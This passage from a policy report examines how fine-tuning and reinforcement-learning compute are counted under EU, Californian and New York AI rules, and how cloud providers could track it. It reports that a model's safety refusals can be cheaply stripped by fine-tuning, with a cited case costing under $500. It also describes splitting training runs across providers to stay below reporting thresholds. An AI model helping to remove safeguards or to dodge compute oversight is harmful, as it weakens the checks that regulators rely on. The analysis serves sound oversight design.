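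Better methods could also change the result. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's training curve became twice as steep, it would match the curve for thinking time. Epoch AI thinks there has probably been considerable progress of this kind since o1 and o3, when reinforcement learning was still a small part of training costs and OpenAI had little reason to economize.

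Epoch AI also replies that long answers are getting cheaper. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, near the low end of the estimate. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models and exaggerate the trend.

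Both arguments make training compute a less reliable measure of capability. If Ord is right, a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds much less general ability than a FLOP of pretraining, and a model's performance depends partly on the compute used when people run it. If Epoch AI is right, the same amount of reinforcement learning achieves more each year, so any fixed conversion between reinforcement learning compute and pretraining compute would soon be wrong.

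### Does the base model set the limit?

Another view is that later training mostly brings out abilities the base model already gained in pretraining. If so, overseeing pretraining would still cover most of the risk. DeepSeek's researchers give the premise some support, concluding that pretrained checkpoints already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". V3's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select and strengthen the good ones. R1-Zero's rewards carried little information, which is consistent with this view.

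OpenAI's cybersecurity result also fits, since specialized training couldn't overcome gpt-oss's general weaknesses. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling pretraining while OpenAI relied on post-training.

But an overseer can know that the base model sets a limit without knowing where it is. Someone who tested V3's base model on AIME at the end of pretraining would have recorded 15.6%, about a fifth of the score R1-Zero reached with at most 2% more compute. Overseeing pretraining covers this risk only if evaluators also estimate what later training could achieve, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

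Models also differ in how much room they have left to improve. V3's base model had no reinforcement learning, whereas gpt-oss had already had a great deal. This probably explains much of the difference between V3's gain of 62 points and gpt-oss's barely measurable one. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss therefore does not carry over to an open-weight base model.

A base model's limit can also rise after its release, because people can keep applying better training methods to open weights for years. If reinforcement learning has gained as much efficiency as Epoch AI suspects, an estimate of the limit made at release will be too low.

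An overseer may also have no authority over the pretraining. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 in China, and Cursor, an American company, trained it further. US authorities could not have inspected the pretraining, but they could have asked Cursor and its compute providers about the later training. When developers build on foreign open models, large fine-tuning runs may be the only training their own government can oversee.

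### Small runs can matter too

Large runs matter mainly because they can add capabilities. Misuse often depends instead on removing a capable model's refusals of harmful requests, which takes very little compute. The DeepSeek team warns that further fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model like R1. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. The 2026 risk-management framework for open-weight models states that current safeguards typically fail against the range of changes later users could make.

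According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a 2026 safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found that an expert tester needed less than $500 of compute and about 10 hours of work to cut the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5%. The model appeared to keep nearly all of its capabilities. The result comes from one expert and one model, so it does not show how easily a novice could do the same.

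At $2 per GPU-hour, $500 buys 250 GPU-hours, about 1/600 of what DeepSeek-R1 took. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per GPU, that is at most 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of the estimated compute behind Kimi K2.5. Any plausible rule based on total compute would miss a change that small.

Job size is therefore a better indicator of how much capability a run might add than of how much harm might follow, though DeepSeek-R1 shows that it is inexact even for capability. Purpose is even harder to judge from size. Wallace and colleagues point out that training for legitimate work in science or cybersecurity can also produce dangerous skills, so two jobs with the same hardware profile and similar data could have very different aims.

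Providers could not solve this by lowering the job size that triggers closer review. Full fine-tuning on a billion tokens took 290 accelerator-hours in the earlier example, so a limit low enough to catch a 250-hour job would also flag many ordinary customers.

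## How do laws and proposals count fine-tuning compute?

The rules in force in the EU and California add fine-tuning compute to the compute used to train the base model. They differ on who is responsible when one company pretrains a model and another trains it further, as with Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5. In both places the duties fall on developers, who know what they trained and what model they started from, which compute providers usually don't know.

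### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act's "provider", or more clearly "model provider", is the company that puts a model on the market under its own name, not a cloud company.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the Act. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They use two absolute thresholds:

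- Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission normally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose. This is roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.
- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure in the Act itself, the law presumes that the model is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line, which may be before training ends.

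When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the original total. MiniMax's continued pretraining of MiniMax-Text-01 would count this way. Another company that trains the model further becomes the model provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If a company builds on someone else's model and can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant absolute threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

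For base models without systemic risk, the fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If a company knows that its base model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it can use up to 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning before it becomes the model provider. A company that can't estimate the base model's compute becomes the provider after a thirtieth of that amount, or about 23,000 H100-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

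The Commission prefers a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch developers who make only minor changes to large models. But a relative threshold also allows more compute for modifying larger models. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, another company could use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without becoming its provider. That is more than three times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

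The test also doesn't track capability closely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took at most 2% of its base model's pretraining compute, so another company could have made the same large gains in mathematics while staying far below one third. If two companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, neither exceeds a third, although the final model has had 60% more training. The guidelines' rules on modifiers don't address successive modifications like these.

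A company that counts as a model provider only because it modified an existing model has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version inherits that status, and the company takes on the full set of safety duties.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expected few modifications to meet the test, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* describes companies that become model providers by modifying a model as exceptional cases. Cursor launched Composer 2 eight months after the guidelines came out.

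### Which operations count

The guidelines also include a general rule that the developer of a model with systemic risk should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that updates the weights | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
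| Training any existing weights the developer starts from or merges in | Training the larger model in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data |
| | Training separate reward models |
| | Recomputing activations to save memory |

Distillation means training a model on the output of another model. DeepSeek trained its six smaller reasoning models mostly on answers from its larger ones. For the smaller models, DeepSeek would have to count the compute used to generate those answers, if they weren't public, but not the compute used to train the larger models.

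By the same logic, reinforcement-learning rollouts should count, though the guidelines don't name them. Composer's training used them heavily, so whether they count could change its total considerably.

LoRA gets no special treatment, so a LoRA run counts for about two thirds as much as full fine-tuning on the same text.

Developers can estimate the total compute from the hardware or from the model's design, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Recomputing all activations adds a forward pass for each token, which raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight. Unless the developer subtracted this extra work, an estimate from the hardware would be a third too high, which exceeds the 30% margin.

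### Composer 2.5 under the EU rules

Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own training, which leaves 15% for the base model. Cursor's training therefore used about 5.7 times the base model's compute, or 17 times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2, Cursor's training accounted for about three quarters of the compute, which is about three times the base model's compute and nine times the threshold.

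This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of the compute in FLOP, because a company crosses the threshold once its share of the combined compute passes 25%. Some of Cursor's 85% may be experiments or tests that the Commission would leave out, but it would have to leave out about 94% of Cursor's compute for Composer 2.5 to fall below the threshold.

The absolute thresholds do require an estimate, and sources disagree about the base. Digital Applied reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot's figures, used earlier, give that amount for Kimi K2 and roughly 15 trillion more for K2.5. The table uses both, with 32 billion active parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

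| | Base trained on 15.5 trillion tokens | Base trained on 30.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One third of the base | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 in total | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

Both totals are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ used in American state laws. By this estimate, EU law would presume that Composer 2.5 has systemic risk, although its base model falls below 10²⁵ and isn't presumed to have systemic risk based on compute. The compute Cursor added exceeds 10²⁵ by itself, so the presumption would apply whether or not the base model's compute counts.

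If Cursor's 85% is a share of GPU time, the estimate is probably too high, because reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pretraining and so accounts for a smaller share of operations. If Cursor's chips did a third as much useful arithmetic per hour as Moonshot's, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the larger base but 8.6 × 10²⁴ with the smaller one, just under the threshold. Composer 2.5 would still pass the one-third test, because Cursor's part would be 1.9 times the base.

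If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it can also contest the presumption by showing that Composer 2.5 doesn't match the most advanced models. Cursor would bear the burden of proof, and the Commission wouldn't accept safety measures as a reason to exempt the model.

The model that Cursor is training with SpaceXAI could cross the American thresholds, because ten times Composer 2.5's total compute would be between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since the model is being trained from scratch, that compute doesn't have to be divided between two companies' models.

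### California, New York and the question of who trained the model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The bill has no one-third test for fine-tuning compute.

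The law's definition of a frontier developer is less clear. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If one company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model exceeds the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used enough to meet the threshold on its own.

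On a strict reading, the definition makes neither company a frontier developer. It could be read more broadly to make the second company responsible for the total, because the threshold also counts the original run and the law doesn't specify that the same company must have performed it. The EU's rules avoid this gap because, although the second company added only 22% of the original compute, the first company's model was already far above 10²⁵.

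A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Someone who modifies a model but falls outside the definition of a frontier developer has none of these duties.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same counting rule and definition of a developer (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). An earlier version required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, and it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation rule. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*,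 from the law firm Wiley.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier AI. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models.

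### Earlier American rules and a treaty proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the 10²⁶ figure that the states later adopted. It required developers to report on models trained above that level, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It didn't specify whether fine-tuning by a second company counted. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

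California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model created a new covered model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. Otherwise, the result counted as a derivative of the original, and much of the responsibility stayed with the original developer.

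Cursor may have used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations on its part of Composer 2.5, but the bill would not have covered that work because the base model, Kimi K2.5, was too small to be a covered model. The California Legislature also wanted a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

SB 1047 would have gone further than the current state laws by requiring companies that operate computing clusters to check their customers. According to a 2024 California Assembly committee analysis, an operator would have had to ask whether a customer with enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so.

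The US Commerce Department proposed a similar federal duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the reporting duty by deliberately not looking.

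The BIS proposal defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it left open the size of the models it would cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical criteria later. A provider would have had to decide whether a fine-tuning job could produce a covered model, and the answer could depend on a base model the provider couldn't see.

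The rule was still a proposal when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021.

A treaty draft published in 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A separate limit for post-training makes sense under such a ban because powerful base models already exist, and with only the general limit, a developer could apply almost 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning to one of them.

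Even the lower limit would allow large gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would have been below the post-training limit. The draft would also require clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about six months to reach 10²³ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each.

| Rule | Main thresholds | How later training counts | Status in December 2026 |
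|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP | Adds to the total; another company becomes the model provider above one third of the original compute | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Adds to the total | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Adds to the total | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model | Vetoed in 2024 |
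| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Not specified | Rescinded in 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Separate limit of 10²³ for post-training | Proposal |

The EU is the only one of these with strong powers to check compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies that released general-purpose models before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

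### What a compute provider can't add up

A compute provider that wanted to apply these rules to a customer wouldn't know how much compute the base model took. Suppose a customer's job takes about one million H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the usual speed. The bill is the same whichever model the job started from. If it started from Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, which took 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, the job used 1.4 times the original compute, well over the one-third threshold. If it started from Kimi K2.5, it may have used only about a quarter of the original compute, and the customer isn't a model provider under the test.

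An absolute threshold has the same problem. If the customer had already pretrained the base model elsewhere with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the million hours would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the job had started from random weights, the total would be about a seventh of that threshold.

Knowing the base model's name would help only if someone had published its training compute or enough information to estimate it. For Kimi K2.5, two reports of the token count differ by a factor of two. Customers can declare the base model, and attestation may one day support this, but the provider would still need a reliable compute figure for each model in the chain.

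A developer doesn't have this problem with its own models. It is also the only party that knows which of its jobs were failed experiments, and the EU lets it leave those out. If Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI is right, a provider that added up all of OpenAI's research jobs could overstate the final model's compute about tenfold.

### Compute accounting as a fallback

A provider can still measure how much arithmetic a customer could have done on its machines. The Commission's formula for developers who estimate compute from hardware works for providers too:

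compute = accelerators × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. At an assumed utilization of 50%, this is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 30% that Olmo 3's pretraining reached, including stoppages, it would be 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The upper limit, at 100% utilization, is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

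That limit assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a provider that wants a safe upper limit should calculate it from the chip's speed in its fastest number format, which at least doubles the H100's figure.

The next table converts the thresholds into H100-hours with 16-bit arithmetic. The middle column assumes each chip runs at peak speed, so it gives the fewest H100-hours needed to reach each threshold. The last column assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is closer to what real training achieves.

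| Threshold | H100-hours at peak speed | H100-hours at typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (EU fallback, ordinary base) | 9,400 | 23,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP (EU general-purpose; treaty limit for post-training) | 28,000 | 69,000 |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (EU fallback, base with systemic risk) | 940,000 | 2.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU systemic risk) | 2.8 million | 6.9 million |
| 10²⁶ operations (California and New York) | 28 million | 69 million |

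Chip-hours are useful for ruling out customers who can't have reached a compute threshold. Someone who has used 100,000 H100-hours at a cloud provider can't have done 10²⁵ FLOP of new training there, whether the job was pretraining, LoRA or anything else. For a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, only a handful of customers would need a closer look.

Compute accounting gives an upper bound only on the compute a customer adds. If a rule sets an absolute threshold on a model's total compute, accounting can identify customers whose added compute could have crossed it on its own, but it misses those who crossed it by adding a little compute to a model that was already close.

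### False reports and customers' privacy

Accounting can also err in the opposite direction, by flagging customers who aren't training at all. A company that answers users' questions on 10,000 H100s would use 28 million H100-hours in under four months. Without classifying workloads, the provider would have to flag the company as a possible trainer of a frontier model, and again a few months later.

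A classifier that separates training from inference could remove many of these cases, but it would also remove reinforcement-learning rollouts, which probably belong in the total under the EU's rule on synthetic data. A provider that excludes all inference will therefore undercount runs like Cursor's, but one that includes it will report chatbot companies.

The Commerce Department's proposal would have encouraged providers to report too much. It covered transactions that "could result" in the training of a covered model, and a provider that failed to report one would have had to defend its judgement later. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that, if the criteria were broad, the department might receive reports on nearly every foreign customer training an AI model. Officials would then have had to find the few important cases themselves.

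False reports also expose customers, because the size and timing of a job can reveal that a company is preparing a new model. Many cloud companies develop models that compete with their customers'. Accounting is less intrusive than reading code or data because it uses billing records the provider already has. A provider could send a regulator only the customer's identity and total compute for a fixed period. The regulator could then ask the customer about the base model, so the provider would not need to know what it was.

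Under this division of work, the regulator would see many compute totals that turn out to be no cause for concern. A higher reporting threshold would reduce that number but miss more of the fine-tuning runs that add a modest amount of compute to a powerful base model.

### Runs divided among providers

A customer can also keep each provider's total low by dividing the work among several providers. In a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They conclude that detecting it is probably feasible.

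Gradient traffic makes it difficult to split pretraining between distant providers at the same time, but using them one after another is much easier. The customer can train at one provider for two weeks, save a checkpoint and continue at the next. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could move the 840-gigabyte checkpoint of the earlier 70-billion-parameter example in 11 minutes. If the customer divides a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among four providers, each hosts 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

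Reinforcement learning can run in several places at once, as it did for Composer 2. Splitting a run this way could hide it, but using several providers isn't suspicious in itself, since large single clusters are hard to find.

The simplest defence is for every provider to report its customers' totals to one authority, which could add up each customer's totals and compare the sum with the threshold. The reporting level would have to be below the legal limit. Catching a run of 10²⁶ operations divided equally among ten providers would require each to report customers who had done 10²⁵ operations, which could take as few as 2.8 million H100-hours at peak 16-bit speed. Lowering the level would also cover a larger number of ordinary customers.

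A customer could hide its total compute by renting through subsidiaries or resellers, since the authority would see several unrelated companies with moderate totals. The identity checks in the Commerce proposal, which extended to foreign resellers, would have made this harder. Job records could also help link the accounts. For example, one account's run might end with a large checkpoint leaving the cluster just before another account's run begins elsewhere by loading a checkpoint of the same size. Neither event is unusual, so the authority would need several such matches to have good evidence.

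Combined records would still leave out machines outside the reporting system. A developer could do part of the work on its own hardware or rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require reports. For example, even complete reports from every American provider would have left out Kimi K2.5's pretraining in China.
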